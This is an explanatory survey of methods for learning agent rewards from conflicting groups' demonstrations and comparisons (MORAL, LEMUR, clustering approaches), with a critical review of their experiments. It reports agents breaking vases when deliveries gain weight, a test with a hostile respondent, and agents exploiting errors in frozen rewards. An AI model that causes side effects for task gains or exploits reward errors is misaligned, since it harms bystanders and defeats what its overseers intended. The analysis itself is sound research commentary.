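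"Sufficiently low" depends on how much the demonstrators' other behaviour overlaps. Suppose the robot can cross a courtyard by the east path, the west path or through a flowerbed. The helpers take the east path 98.99% of the time, the west path 0.01% and the flowerbed 1%. The cleaners do the same with east and west swapped. Under equal weights, the geometric mean for each path is $\sqrt{0.9899\times0.0001}\approx0.00995$, and for the flowerbed it is 0.01. After rescaling, the robot following the compromise policy drives through the flowerbed on about a third of its trips, although each group does so on only one trip in a hundred. The flowerbed's share is this high because the cleaners almost never take the east path and the helpers almost never take the west path, which makes the geometric mean for both paths small.

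This cannot happen when the shared norm is independent of what the groups disagree about. If both groups avoid vases equally well whatever else they are doing, the geometric mean preserves their caution exactly. The task reward does not protect that caution, because a reward of one point per package contains no information about vases or flowerbeds. Peschl therefore notes that his second theorem does not directly apply once the task reward is added to the learned rewards.

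## The MORAL experiments in two simulated worlds

Peschl and colleagues tested MORAL in 2022 in two small grid worlds, Emergency and Delivery, without human participants. Every demonstrator was an agent trained on a hand-written reward, and every respondent was a short program that compared two trajectories by a fixed rule. The experiments can therefore show whether the algorithm recovers a trade-off exactly defined in advance, but not how well it works with people, who answer less consistently. Peschl expected human demonstrations to differ little from artificial ones in worlds this simple, though he acknowledged that the difference had affected training in simulated locomotion. *LEMUR* (2026), which reruns MORAL on simulated robots, notes that the original tests used only grid worlds.

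### Emergency: people first, then the fire

Emergency is a version of Peschl's burning warehouse. An agent and six lost people start in random positions on a 6-by-6 grid, and an episode lasts 75 steps. The agent can move, interact with a neighbouring cell or do nothing, and it rescues people by interacting with them. It again gets its task reward by standing on one cell, here a fire extinguisher in the bottom right corner, which gives 0.1 per step. The agent learns about the people from 50 demonstrations by a demonstrator that rescues them and ignores the fire.

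The respondent prefers whichever trajectory saves more people. If both save the same number, it prefers the one with more time on the extinguisher cell. It answers 25 queries at even intervals during training.

Peschl and colleagues compared MORAL with agents they had trained using hand-set weights, which together trace out an approximate convex coverage set. MORAL's intermediate policies first move towards saving more people, then along this curve towards more firefighting. The final policy lies close to the curve, at a point where the agent saves nearly everyone and spends much of its remaining time on the fire. Over three runs, it averaged 5.76 people saved and 40.08 steps on the extinguisher cell. An agent that ignored the people could spend about 70 steps there, because the walk to the corner takes five steps on average. Rescuing people therefore reduces firefighting by roughly 30 steps.

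This is close to what the respondent asked for, and MORAL found it in one training run instead of one per setting. But the curve is a modest standard. The hand-tuned agents used the same kind of learned reward and the same training algorithm, so they show what careful manual tuning could achieve with these tools, not the best that any agent could do. Emergency also has only two reward components, and an episode is long enough for the agent to rescue everyone and then turn to the fire. In this world, a suitable pair of weights leads to much the same behaviour as a rule that always puts people first, even though such a rule isn't a weighted sum.

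### Delivery: two groups that agree only about vases

Delivery is closer to the robot example and much harder. Its 16-by-16 grid contains 12 delivery points, 12 people who need help, 12 dirty tiles and 8 vases, all in random positions. Vases break when the agent steps on them. The agent earns one point of task reward per delivery. An episode lasts 50 steps, which is too few to finish all 12 items of even one kind.

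Peschl and colleagues trained one demonstrator to help people and another to clean tiles, with one point for each person helped or tile cleaned and a one-point penalty for each vase broken. They recorded 1,000 episodes of each demonstrator. The two demonstrators conflict over how to spend their time, but both avoid breaking vases. The recordings show this shared norm only through the many routes that go around vases.

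Before adding the task reward, Peschl tested how well the two learned rewards could replace hand-written ones. He ran MORAL with target ratios of cleaning to helping from about 1:6 to 6:1 and compared the results with ordinary agents trained on various mixtures of two hand-written rewards, one point per person helped and one per tile cleaned. MORAL's policies covered a similar range of trade-offs but got slightly less done. Peschl had expected this because MORAL's agents also avoided vases, whereas the hand-written rewards ignored them, and some of the ordinary agents broke more than one vase per episode. But the learned rewards may also have lowered performance, since Peschl and colleagues report a drop when they trained a new agent on an AIRL reward. Adding a penalty for vases to the hand-written rewards would have separated the two explanations.

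### Target ratios and the spread of policies

The respondent in Delivery works from a target ratio between packages, people and tiles. It turns a trajectory's three counts into shares $s_i$ that add up to one, turns the target into shares $m_i$ in the same way, and calculates the KL divergence between them:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(s\,\|\,m)=\sum_i s_i\ln\frac{s_i}{m_i}$$

The respondent prefers the trajectory with the smaller value. Broken vases play no part in the calculation.

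If the target is 3:1:1, a shift with six packages, two people and three tiles has a divergence of 0.015. One with five packages, four people and four tiles has a divergence of 0.094, so the respondent picks the first shift, although the agent did more in the second. The respondent would prefer a shift with three packages, one person and one tile to either, because it matches the target exactly. The divergence measures the balance of the work, not the amount, so a low value alone doesn't show that a policy is good.

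Peschl and colleagues ran MORAL with every target that can be made from the numbers 1, 2 and 3. The 27 combinations give 25 different ratios, because 1:1:1, 2:2:2 and 3:3:3 are the same. Each run used 25 queries over 8 million training steps. They then applied the respondent's measure to each trained policy's average counts.

Most of the policies came close to their targets. In one run with a target of 1:2:3, the agent averaged about 3, 5 and 7 on the three objectives, a divergence of 0.004. The largest divergences Peschl plots are around 0.04. An agent that always did equal amounts of all three jobs would have an average divergence of 0.066 over the 27 targets, and a divergence of 0.145 on a target of 1:1:3. The respondent's answers therefore clearly influenced what the agent did. Peschl attributes some of the remaining error to MORAL's limited choice of queries.

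The policies also vary widely, helping roughly two to seven people, cleaning a similar range of tiles and delivering three to six packages. Peschl and colleagues describe them as mostly non-dominated and conclude that MORAL recovers a large part of the convex coverage set. (Peschl writes in his thesis that a substantial number of the points are dominated, but the context suggests that he left out a "not".) The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than in Emergency, because MORAL's policies are compared only with each other. If every policy delivered one package fewer than it could, they could still all be non-dominated in this comparison, and the plot would look just as good.

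### Why more deliveries meant more broken vases

The agent broke more vases when the target favoured deliveries, with policies averaging between about 0.1 and 0.8 broken vases per episode. The task reward doesn't depend on vases, so the agent learns to avoid breaking them only from the two learned rewards, which have less influence when deliveries get more weight.

Suppose that stepping on a vase saves the agent two steps, enough time for a fifth of a delivery, and lowers each learned reward by 0.15. With weights of 0.2 on deliveries and 0.4 on each norm, the shortcut adds 0.04 to the total reward through deliveries and subtracts 0.12 through the norms, so the agent goes around. With weights of 0.6 on deliveries and 0.2 on each norm, it adds 0.12 and subtracts 0.06, so the agent breaks the vase.

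Some policies delivered a reasonable number of packages and still broke few vases. Peschl and colleagues see this as evidence that demonstrations can teach a norm without explicit feedback about it. That is true, but MORAL has no separate weight for vases. The agent learned to avoid breaking them as part of the norms of helping and cleaning, so the strength of this shared norm depends on the weights given to those two. A respondent who noticed the breakages could object only by favouring trajectories with more helping or cleaning, which would leave less time for deliveries.

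### A respondent that prefers broken vases

Peschl and colleagues tested MORAL's protection against malicious answers by having the respondent prefer whichever trajectory broke more vases. The respondent gave 25 such answers in each of three training runs, but the agent still broke fewer and fewer vases as training went on.

Both learned rewards favour intact vases, so every combination with non-negative weights does too, unless both weights are zero. The hostile answers can shift weight between helping and cleaning, but this matters little for the vases, since Peschl found that breakage stayed close to zero at every ratio of the two when the respondent was not hostile.

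The hostile answers could still weaken the agent's caution without reversing it. If two trajectories differ only in their vases, no positive weights fit the hostile answer, and the smallest weights come closest. Small weights make the agent act more randomly, which leads it to break vases. In this test, 25 answers were evidently too few for this effect to outweigh what the agent learned from the two rewards.

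Peschl and colleagues state that the protection holds only when every reward component leads to safe behaviour by itself. The task reward in Delivery does not, and they left it out of this test. If it were included, a hostile respondent could put nearly all the weight on deliveries. The agent would still not go looking for vases, because no component rewards breaking them, but it would stop avoiding them. Agents with hand-written rewards and no vase penalty broke up to about 1.4 of the eight vases per episode, which gives an idea of the damage. That is mild, but the same indifference would be much more serious if the agent could run into people. An agent with a job to do needs a task reward, so the test leaves out the case that matters most in practice.

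### The comparison with preference-only learning

Peschl and colleagues compared MORAL with deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, which Christiano and colleagues published in 2017. This method trains a single neural network to predict a reward from states and actions, and uses the Bradley-Terry model to fit the rewards to the respondent's answers. An agent trains on the reward while the network is still being fitted. In Emergency, both methods used the same scripted respondent. The table shows averages and standard deviations over three runs.

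| | MORAL | Preference-only learning |
|---|---|---|
| People saved, out of 6 | 5.76 ± 0.13 | 5.62 ± 0.17 |
| Steps on the extinguisher cell | 40.08 ± 2.9 | 12.32 ± 3.0 |
| Queries | 25 | 1,000 |
| Demonstrations | 50 | None |
| Access to the task reward | Yes | No |
| Training steps | 3 million, plus 3 million for AIRL | 12 million |

The two methods' agents save almost the same number of people, but MORAL's spends more than three times as long fighting the fire. Peschl and colleagues suggest that when the other method's network changes to give more reward for rescues, it can lose what it had learned about the extinguisher. This fits their training curves, in which the other agent learned to fight the fire first and to save people only after many more answers. The respondent's rule may explain that order, because many early trajectories save equally few people, so time on the extinguisher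 cell often decides the answer.

MORAL started with a large advantage. It already had a finished reward for each of the two things the respondent cared about and only had to learn how to weight them, while the rival method had to learn from one-word answers that people and the extinguisher mattered at all. The rival's queries also came at fixed intervals and were not chosen to be informative. The original version of that method uses disagreement among several networks to choose queries, but Peschl left this out because the method's developers had found that it sometimes made results worse. He advises readers to interpret the comparison with care.

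Peschl and colleagues tried to compensate for MORAL's head start by giving the rival more queries and longer training. It is unclear how much longer, because the paper's text gives 6 million steps for MORAL's query stage and its results table gives 3 million. With AIRL included, MORAL trained for either 9 million or 6 million steps in total, so the rival trained for either a third longer or twice as long. Peschl argues that the head start explains why MORAL learned faster, but not why the rival was still worse once its training had converged. This argument is reasonable for the 1,000 answers the rival received, but it doesn't rule out that more answers, or better-chosen ones, would have closed the gap.

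The comparison in Delivery is less informative. The usual respondent ignores vases, so the rival method could not have learned about them from that respondent's answers. Peschl and colleagues therefore trained MORAL first and recorded its average numbers of packages, people, tiles and broken vases. The rival method's respondent then preferred whichever trajectory had the smaller squared error from these four numbers. It answered 5,000 queries per run, compared with 25 for MORAL.

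With targets of 3:1:1, 1:3:1 and 1:1:3, the rival method loosely matched the intended balance of tasks but did not reach Pareto-optimal policies. With the last two targets, it also did not learn to avoid vases. Peschl and colleagues suspect that trajectories with fewer broken vases rarely appeared in the queries, so the network could predict most answers without taking vases into account. The respondent's rule makes this worse, because one extra broken vase adds 1 to the squared error, whereas helping three people too few adds 9.

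The rule also means that the rival could at best match MORAL. If MORAL's agent averages five packages, a trajectory with seven counts as two packages off target, exactly like one with three. Because the teacher penalises the rival for doing better than MORAL, the result is weak evidence about which method finds better policies. It is also unclear whether both methods were trained for the same total number of steps. Peschl says they were, but his settings list 20 million for MORAL (6 million for AIRL on each group's recordings and 8 million for the query stage) and 12 million for the rival.

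The experiments support the narrower claim that demonstrations and a hand-written task reward can replace a great many comparisons, and that a network that learns everything from comparisons can miss an objective that seldom affects the answers. They don't show how much MORAL gains from keeping its rewards separate, because the preference-only network didn't have the same information. Ibarz and colleagues had already published a way to start a preference-based reward from demonstrations in 2018, although Peschl and colleagues point out that it does not account for demonstrators who conflict. Peschl also expects preference-only learning to do better than MORAL, given enough answers, on norms that involve complicated sequences of actions, because AIRL has trouble learning them.

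## Learning every reward from comparisons and returning a set of policies

MORAL needs someone to demonstrate each norm, fixes the learned rewards before the main training starts, and produces a single policy for everyone. In *LEMUR*, published in July 2026, Adikari and colleagues argue instead for learning every reward from comparison queries, updating the rewards while the agent trains, and returning several policies for people to choose from. They present a method of the same name that does this.

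Their first reason is that demonstrations may not exist. Few people could make a one-legged robot hop by controlling its joints, even though they can watch two attempts and say which looks steadier. Comparisons also let different people judge what they know about. An ordinary operator can tell whether a robot arm has placed an object correctly, but judging whether the movement will wear out the machine may require an expert.

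A reward learned from recordings is also reliable only for behaviour that resembles the recordings. As the agent improves, it reaches situations that the demonstrators never did, and training will push it towards any that the reward network overvalues. If the network is fixed, nobody can correct the mistake. Choosing among finished policies also lets people see what each trade-off leads to before they accept one. MORAL's respondent compares trajectories from a policy that is still changing and never sees the policies that other weights would have produced.

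The approach gives up some information by not using a hand-written task reward. The delivery robot's designers would have to use comparisons to teach it that packages matter, although they could have written this down in one line. The approach also needs far more answers than MORAL, which only has to learn a few weights.

### Comparisons under stated weights

Mu, Luan and Jia (2025), in *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, attach a set of weights to every comparison query. They might ask which of two trajectories is better if deliveries have a weight of 0.6 and helping has a weight of 0.4, rather than which is better overall. The respondent can also answer that neither is better. A single neural network outputs one reward for each component and learns from all the answers through the Bradley-Terry model. MORAL also uses that model, but to learn the weights when the rewards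 are already known.

Varying the weights lets the network separate the components. Suppose one shift has ten packages delivered and one person helped, and another has four packages delivered and eight people helped. The first has six more packages but seven fewer people helped, so the respondent should prefer it whenever packages have a weight above $7/13\approx0.54$. If the respondent picks the second shift at a weight of 0.5 and the first at 0.6, the network learns that the gap in helping is between 1 and 1.5 times as large as the gap in deliveries. If every query used the same weights, the network could learn only which shift had the higher total.

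The agent's policy is also a single network. It takes the weights as an input, so it can represent a different policy for each trade-off, and an operator can switch between them after training. Mu and colleagues suggest that the operator of an energy store might put more weight on cost when electricity is expensive. During training, the algorithm regularly draws 300 pairs of short trajectories from the agent's experience, collects a preference between the two in each pair under ten sets of weights, and updates the reward network with the 3,000 preferences. It then recalculates the rewards for all its stored experience.

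Mu and colleagues prove that a search over all weights finds every policy on a convex Pareto front if the respondent can compare arbitrarily long trajectories under any weights without contradiction. For shorter trajectories, they give a minimum length that guarantees each policy found is on the front. This minimum is 528 steps when the discount factor is 0.99, weighted rewards are at most 1 per step, and totals differ by at least 1. Their experiments used trajectories of 3 to 10 steps, so the guarantee is of little use in judging the results for most of their tasks.

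A program that knew the true rewards answered all the queries. Mu and colleagues compared their agent with an oracle, an agent that used the same learning algorithm but received the true rewards directly. Their agent roughly matched the oracle's average weighted return on three standard test problems, though it found a poorer range of trade-offs in one of them. Its average weighted return was higher than the oracle's in a simulated energy store and on a simulated motorway. They suggest that the oracle on the motorway first learned to drive aggressively and then had to recover from the collisions. An oracle of this kind shows what one algorithm achieves with the true rewards, which isn't the best achievable result.

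### Two kinds of weights in LEMUR

Mu and colleagues suggest treating people who disagree, such as drivers who want speed and drivers who want caution, as weighting the same components differently. LEMUR instead learns a separate reward model for each respondent, so it uses weights at two levels.

At the lower level, each simulated respondent $j$ has a profile $\boldsymbol{\omega}_j$, a set of weights on the environment's hidden reward components $\mathbf{r}$, and their utility is $u_j=\boldsymbol{\omega}_j\cdot\mathbf{r}$. At the upper level, the weights $\mathbf{w}$ determine how much each respondent counts. Suppose a shop owner's profile is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) on packages, people and tiles, and a helper's is (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). The courier policy from the first table, with ten packages, one person and one tile, gives the owner a utility of 6.4 and the helper 2.8. If the two count equally, the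 courier policy scores 4.6 and the all-rounder scores 5.4.

The two levels collapse into one when the utilities are weighted sums of the same components:

$$\sum_j w_j u_j=\Big(\sum_j w_j\boldsymbol{\omega}_j\Big)\cdot\mathbf{r}$$

Counting the owner and the helper equally therefore gives packages, people and tiles weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Changing how much each respondent counts can only move the agent between their profiles.

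### How LEMUR trains

Before LEMUR has any answers, the agent explores for 50,000 to 100,000 steps, depending on the environment, and earns a reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited. This produces a varied pool of trajectories to ask about. An untrained agent acting at random would produce many pairs in which nothing worth comparing happens.

The respondents then answer queries about pairs from this pool. Each respondent's model outputs one number per hidden component, as in Mu and colleagues' method, but trains only on that respondent's answers. For each query, LEMUR draws weights from a probability distribution centred on the respondent's profile. With LEMUR's settings, a profile of (0.6, 0.4) gives a first weight between about 0.51 and 0.69 roughly two-thirds of the time. The respondent answers according to the drawn weights, and the model learns from both the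 answer and the weights. LEMUR combines the model's outputs into a single reward for respondent $j$ using the original profile $\boldsymbol{\omega}_j$.

Six policies now train on different mixtures of these rewards. With two respondents, the policies start with evenly spaced weightings of the two respondents' rewards, and the algorithm adjusts the weights during training. All six learn from a shared store of experience. After every new round of answers, LEMUR recalculates the rewards in this store, because the policies would otherwise train on values from outdated reward models. Queries, recalculation and training repeat until the run ends.

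LEMUR takes all its queries, even late ones, from the pool it collected before training, which weakens the argument about frozen rewards. The reward models keep improving, but the respondents never judge what the trained policies do. If a policy learns a new behaviour that a reward model scores too highly, further answers about the old pool may not correct the mistake. Mu and colleagues' method draws its queries from experience near the current policy, so they reflect the agent's current behaviour more closely.

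### Results in four environments

Adikari and colleagues tested LEMUR with two scripted respondents in each of four environments. In MO-LunarLander, a spacecraft lands using its engines. MO-Hopper simulates a one-legged robot, MO-Cheetah simulates a two-legged robot, and MO-MetaWorld simulates a robot arm that closes a drawer.

| Environment | Hidden reward component | Respondent A's weight | Respondent B's weight |
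|---|---|---|---|
| MO-LunarLander | Approach to the landing pad | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| MO-LunarLander | Fuel for the main engine | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| MO-LunarLander | Fuel for the side engines | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| MO-LunarLander | Landing or crash at the end | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| MO-Hopper | Speed | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| MO-Hopper | Height of the jumps | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| MO-Hopper | Energy used | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| MO-Cheetah | Speed | 0.6 | 0.4 |
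| MO-Cheetah | Control cost | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| MO-MetaWorld | Progress in closing the drawer | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| MO-MetaWorld | Effort of the arm's movements | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The profiles of the two respondents in MO-LunarLander don't match the main text, which describes one as wanting precise landings and the other as wanting to save fuel. Both respondents put 0.6 on approaching the landing pad and 0.05 on the landing itself, and they differ only in which engine's fuel they care about.

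Adikari and colleagues compared LEMUR with an oracle that trains on the true utilities, MORAL, Mu and colleagues' method, and three other methods. The first, a "naive" agent, pooled everyone's answers into one reward model. The second, a "utilitarian" agent, learned separate rewards and maximised their average. The third learned rewards from comparisons and applied a fixed fairness rule. LEMUR came closest to the oracle on both respondents' utilities in all four environments, and its arm closed the drawer more reliably than the others.

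They also measured the quality of the set of policies using hypervolume and sparsity. Hypervolume is the size of the region that the policies dominate, measured from a fixed reference point. If only packages and people matter and the reference point is zero, the courier and helper policies together cover an area of 38, and adding the all-rounder raises it to 46. Sparsity is the average squared gap between neighbouring policies, so a lower value means they are closer together. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five training runs.

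| Environment | Hypervolume, LEMUR | Hypervolume, Mu and colleagues | Sparsity, LEMUR | Sparsity, Mu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MO-LunarLander (hypervolume in ten thousands) | 1.10 ± 0.03 | 1.09 ± 0.06 | 3.1 ± 2.7 | 4.1 ± 1.4 |
| MO-Hopper (millions) | 3.67 ± 0.28 | 2.27 ± 0.03 | 250 ± 6 | 1,068 ± 355 |
| MO-Cheetah (ten millions) | 4.86 ± 0.13 | 4.90 ± 0.12 | 3,002 ± 1,581 | 4,129 ± 2,826 |
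| MO-MetaWorld (millions) | 2.40 ± 0.97 | 3.03 ± 2.25 | 429 ± 423 | 3,814 ± 3,619 |

LEMUR's set is clearly better only on MO-Hopper, where the ranking of states by its learned rewards was also much closer to the ranking by the true utilities, with a rank correlation of 0.95 compared with 0.51 for Mu and colleagues' method. In the other three environments, the hypervolumes are too close or too variable to show which method is better.

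Adikari and colleagues attribute the difference to Mu and colleagues' model having to average over conflicting answers when several respondents share it. This would not happen in the method as Mu and colleagues published it. The scripted respondents all calculate their answers from the same hidden components, so two respondents who judge a pair under the same weights always agree. Since the model is given the weights behind each answer, it has no conflicting answers to average. In the appendix on the baselines, respondents answer under their own fixed weights, so the rerun may have broken the match between stated weights and answers that the method relies on.

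The utilitarian agent's consistently low returns are also puzzling. Adikari and colleagues take them as evidence that combining conflicting rewards into one number harms learning. But each of LEMUR's six policies also maximises a single weighted sum, and equal weights give exactly the utilitarian agent's objective. Something else must account for much of the gap. The shared store of experience is one candidate, since removing it hurt LEMUR more than removing any other part they tested.

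### More conflict and more respondents

Adikari and colleagues increased the conflict between the two respondents on MO-Cheetah by moving their profiles from (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) to (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). They measured returns on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the oracle. LEMUR's return stayed above 0.9 for both respondents at every level of conflict. On MO-Hopper, it reached 81–87% of the oracle's return with the usual profiles and 86–97% when respondent B put more weight on jumping.

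The respondents on MO-Cheetah disagree less than their profiles suggest. Adikari and colleagues also tried a simple way to make compromise policies, training one policy for each respondent and averaging the two networks' parameters. It worked badly. An even average earned 820 for respondent A and 498 for respondent B, while a mixture of four parts A's network to one part B's earned 2,332 and 1,485. Both utilities combine the same two components, so the second mixture's scores imply a return of about 4,025 for speed and −208 for control cost. Speed thus accounts for nearly all of either respondent's utility. Even a respondent with a profile of (0.1, 0.9) would value this policy at about 215 and prefer it to a robot that stands still and scores zero.

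Adikari and colleagues also trained the six policies on randomly changing mixtures of the two respondents' rewards, so that no policy specialised in serving either of them. Both respondents did about as well as before. This is further evidence that, in this environment, a good compromise serves both respondents and a set of specialised policies adds little.

LEMUR also stayed close to the oracle with three and four respondents on MO-Cheetah, which shows that it can train more reward models at once. These experiments don't test a wider range of values, because the environment still has only two objectives, speed and control cost, and each additional respondent just weights them differently.

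### The rerun of MORAL

MORAL improved early on MO-LunarLander and MO-Hopper but did not keep improving. On MO-Hopper, its returns peaked midway through training and then fell steadily. Adikari and colleagues say this fits a known problem with frozen rewards, in which the agent moves away from the behaviour the rewards were trained on and starts to exploit errors in those rewards.

According to their appendices, they first trained an expert agent on each respondent's true utility for a million steps and recorded 50 episodes of its behaviour. AIRL then learned a reward from each set of recordings, and MORAL learned the weights of these two rewards from up to 5,000 active queries, with no separate task reward. They also replaced PPO with soft actor-critic, which reuses stored experience, and checked on MO-Cheetah that this improved MORAL's results.

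Demonstrations from an agent trained on the exact utility favor MORAL in some ways, because few real demonstrators are as consistent. But the reward networks depended only on the state, while the robot's energy use and the fuel burned by each of the lunar lander's engines depend on actions. Much of the respondents' disagreement is about energy and fuel use, which these networks can capture only indirectly. Fu and colleagues' proof for AIRL doesn't cover rewards that depend on actions either.

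MORAL's learned weights are another possible cause. Adikari and colleagues report that the weights collapsed on MO-Cheetah, and they attribute this to how MORAL updates its probability distribution. In describing the rerun, they don't list MORAL's normalisation step, which keeps early answers from ruling out good weights. If they left it out, that might explain the collapse.

The drop on MO-Hopper could therefore come from frozen rewards, rewards that ignore actions, badly learned weights or some combination of these. Adikari and colleagues ran neither MORAL with rewards that keep updating nor LEMUR with rewards frozen partway through, either of which would have helped separate the causes. The result shows that this version of MORAL worked poorly on simulated robots, but it is weak evidence that frozen rewards caused the drop.

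### Six policies against one

The scoring also favours LEMUR. For each respondent, Adikari and colleagues report the best return that any policy in the set achieved in recent episodes. They acknowledge that the best episodes for respondents A and B can come from different policies. MORAL and the other methods that train one policy have to use that policy for both respondents.

In the delivery robot example, suppose one method returns the courier, helper and all-rounder policies, and another returns only the all-rounder. The first method scores 6.4 for the shop owner, from the courier policy, and 6.0 for the helper, from the helper policy. The second scores 5.6 and 5.2. The first looks better for both people, but the robot can follow only one policy at a time, and no policy in the example achieves both 6.4 and 6.0. If the robot works as a courier, the helper gets 2.8, and if it works as a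 helper, the owner gets 4.4.

This way of scoring makes sense when each person has a separate robot, because everyone can use a different policy. When people share a robot, it would be fairer to choose one policy from LEMUR's set before scoring, or to run MORAL several times with different target trade-offs and score its policies as a set too. Adikari and colleagues compare single compromise policies on a fairness measure, but only with Mu and colleagues' method. The comparison between those two methods is fair in this respect, since both had six policies.

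### Whether people can judge under stated weights

A program can easily decide which trajectory is better under weights of 0.62 and 0.38, but a person would have to know what one unit of each component means, estimate both totals and combine them. *Multi-Objective Controller Synthesis with Uncertain Human Preferences* (2021) notes that people may find it hard even to come up with weights for their own objectives. Comparing trajectories under somebody else's weights, given to two decimal places, is probably even harder. Mu and colleagues assume that people can do this and suggest relaxing the assumption in later work.

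People find it easier to judge one criterion at a time. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (2021) proposes collecting separate comparisons for criteria such as comfort and speed, because overall comparisons alone cannot reveal that people's answers depend on several criteria. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried this with real robots and let annotators name the criteria. In a task where a robot moved toast onto a plate, the annotators compared 295 pairs of trajectories and gave over 1,477 answers under 41 labels. Each answer took about half as long to collect as an overall preference, because people could judge several criteria after watching a pair once.

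In Mu and colleagues' notation, a question about a single criterion is a query that gives one component a weight of 1 and the others 0. They prove that such queries are enough, in principle, to recover any Pareto front, because the answers show whether one policy dominates another. Asking these questions would replace the hardest part of their procedure with a task people can plausibly do.

Without weights or criteria, comparisons can't always identify the rewards. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) studies respondents who can say that one trajectory is better, that the two are equal, or that they are incomparable because each is better in some way. In its model, the answers depend only on the sum of the differences between two trajectories and on how spread out these differences are. With two objectives,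 the answers reveal both, except for which is which and the scale of the conflict between them. With three or more, infinitely many reward vectors fit the answers equally well. For example, differences of (3, 0, 0) and (2, 2, −1) have the same sum and spread, so the answers can't show whether a trajectory is better on one objective or better on two and worse on the third.

LEMUR can avoid this problem because it needs only each respondent's total utility. In one test on MO-Cheetah, Adikari and colleagues replaced each vector model with three ordinary networks that predicted a single reward and didn't use the profile. The policies still improved steadily for both respondents, though their returns were lower and varied more between runs. In a small trial with people, the respondents followed a short written instruction instead of numerical weights. LEMUR therefore benefits from stated weights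 but doesn't require them. Mu and colleagues' method depends on them much more, because without them a single shared model can't separate the objectives.

### Who chooses from the set

Adikari and colleagues intend each stakeholder to choose the policy that serves them best, and they leave open which choice is fair. LEMUR does not infer a compromise. The owner and the helper who share a robot therefore choose two different policies, and they still need a rule or a person to decide which one the robot follows, just as MORAL needs someone to answer its queries.

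An algorithm can help one person choose a trade-off. In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) trained a policy that takes reward weights as input, then inferred a user's weights from demonstrations, comparisons or written instructions. Weights inferred from one demonstration had a cosine similarity of 0.71 to those set by experts, where 1 means the same proportions. Comparisons between groups of trajectories gave up to 0.94. The method requires known rewards, but the same step of inferring weights could follow LEMUR's training. This would resemble MORAL's search for weights but improve on it, because the respondent would compare policies that had already learned different trade-offs instead of relying on chance differences between two runs of the same policy.

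However, a small set may not contain the policy that people want. Six policies can cover the range between two respondents in weight steps of 0.2, but the same spacing takes 21 policies for three respondents and 56 for four. LEMUR kept six policies in all its experiments, including those with four respondents. If an acceptable compromise lies between these policies, people have to accept a neighbouring one or train another. A single policy that takes the weights as an input avoids the gaps in principle, but it has to learn all the trade-offs well enough for its behaviour to reflect the chosen weights.

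## One policy per group, or a rule fixed in advance

*LEMUR* leaves people to choose from a set of policies, and MORAL lets one respondent set the weights for everyone. Two other approaches deal with disagreement more directly. One sorts people into groups that want similar things and gives each group its own policy. The other fixes a rule for combining people's interests, such as giving extra weight to whoever is worst off, before anyone answers a query.

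### People who share values but weigh them differently

*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) assumes that members of a society largely agree about what each value means but disagree about how much it matters. Residents who watch two of the delivery robot's shifts would then agree on which was more helpful and which left the street cleaner, even if they disagree about which was better overall. The model has one reward vector $\mathbf{R}$ for the whole society, with a component for each value. Each resident $j$ has weights $W_j$ that add up to one, and prefers the trajectory with the higher total of $W_j\cdot\mathbf{R}$.

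Residents with similar preferences form a cluster, which gets one set of weights and one policy. Clustering is useful because a single compromise between people who want ten packages and people who want eight rescues may please neither side, while a separate policy for every resident would take a lot of computation to train and be hard to inspect. A handful of clusters also gives a town council a readable summary of its residents' preferences.

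For each pair of trajectories, respondents say which one better reflects each value and which one they prefer overall. Unlike respondents in Mu and colleagues' method, they don't have to judge using someone else's numerical weights.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prefer comparisons to demonstrations because a reward learned from recordings may only separate the best behaviour from everything else. The helpers' recordings show that stopping for everyone is good, but they give little evidence of whether a shift with five rescues is much better than one with two. This matters when groups have to compromise, because a compromise is second best by each group's standards. MORAL found a range of compromises in the Delivery world using rewards learned from demonstrations, so the problem isn't always serious, at least in simple environments.

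### Measuring how well the clusters fit

Three measures describe the quality of the result. All of them use discordance, written $d$, which is the share of trajectory pairs that two rankings order differently. Coherence measures how well the shared reward for a value matches what people mean by it. If $\preccurlyeq_{v}$ is the learned ranking for value $v$ and $\preccurlyeq_{v,j}$ is the ranking of person $j$ in a society $J$, then

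$$\text{coherence}(v)=1-\frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j\in J}d(\preccurlyeq_{v},\preccurlyeq_{v,j})$$

Representativeness does the same for overall preferences. It compares each person's ranking $\preccurlyeq^j$ with that of their cluster, $\preccurlyeq^{\beta(j)}$:

$$\text{representativeness}=1-\frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j\in J}d(\preccurlyeq^{\beta(j)},\preccurlyeq^{j})$$

Conciseness is the discordance between the two most similar clusters. It is low when two clusters reflect nearly the same preferences, which suggests one of them is unnecessary.

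Suppose a baker, a florist and a nurse each judge the same ten pairs of shifts. The baker and the florist disagree about one pair. The nurse disagrees with the baker about six pairs and with the florist about five. If each person has their own cluster, representativeness is 1 but conciseness is 0.1. If the florist joins the baker's cluster and the cluster keeps the baker's ranking, representativeness falls to 0.967 and conciseness rises to 0.6.

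To balance representativeness and conciseness, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues minimise $(1-\text{representativeness})/(1+\text{conciseness})$. They designed this score to put representativeness first, and it does so very strongly. In the example, three clusters score 0 and two score 0.021, so the florist keeps a separate policy despite agreeing with the baker nine times out of ten. Any arrangement that fits everyone perfectly scores 0, however many near-duplicate clusters it contains. The algorithm also caps the number of clusters and merges any two whose weights differ by less than 0.05 on every value.

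### How the clusters and policies learn together

The algorithm first learns an initial reward vector and clusters from a fixed set of answers. The agent then explores, each time using the weights of a randomly chosen cluster. At regular intervals, a random group of respondents compares trajectories from the agent's recent experience. The algorithm assigns each respondent to the cluster that best predicts their overall preferences, then adjusts the reward network and the clusters' weights to fit the answers. It prioritizes coherence to avoid distorting the meaning of a value for the sake of predicting overall preferences better. It then recalculates the stored rewards and continues training the agent.

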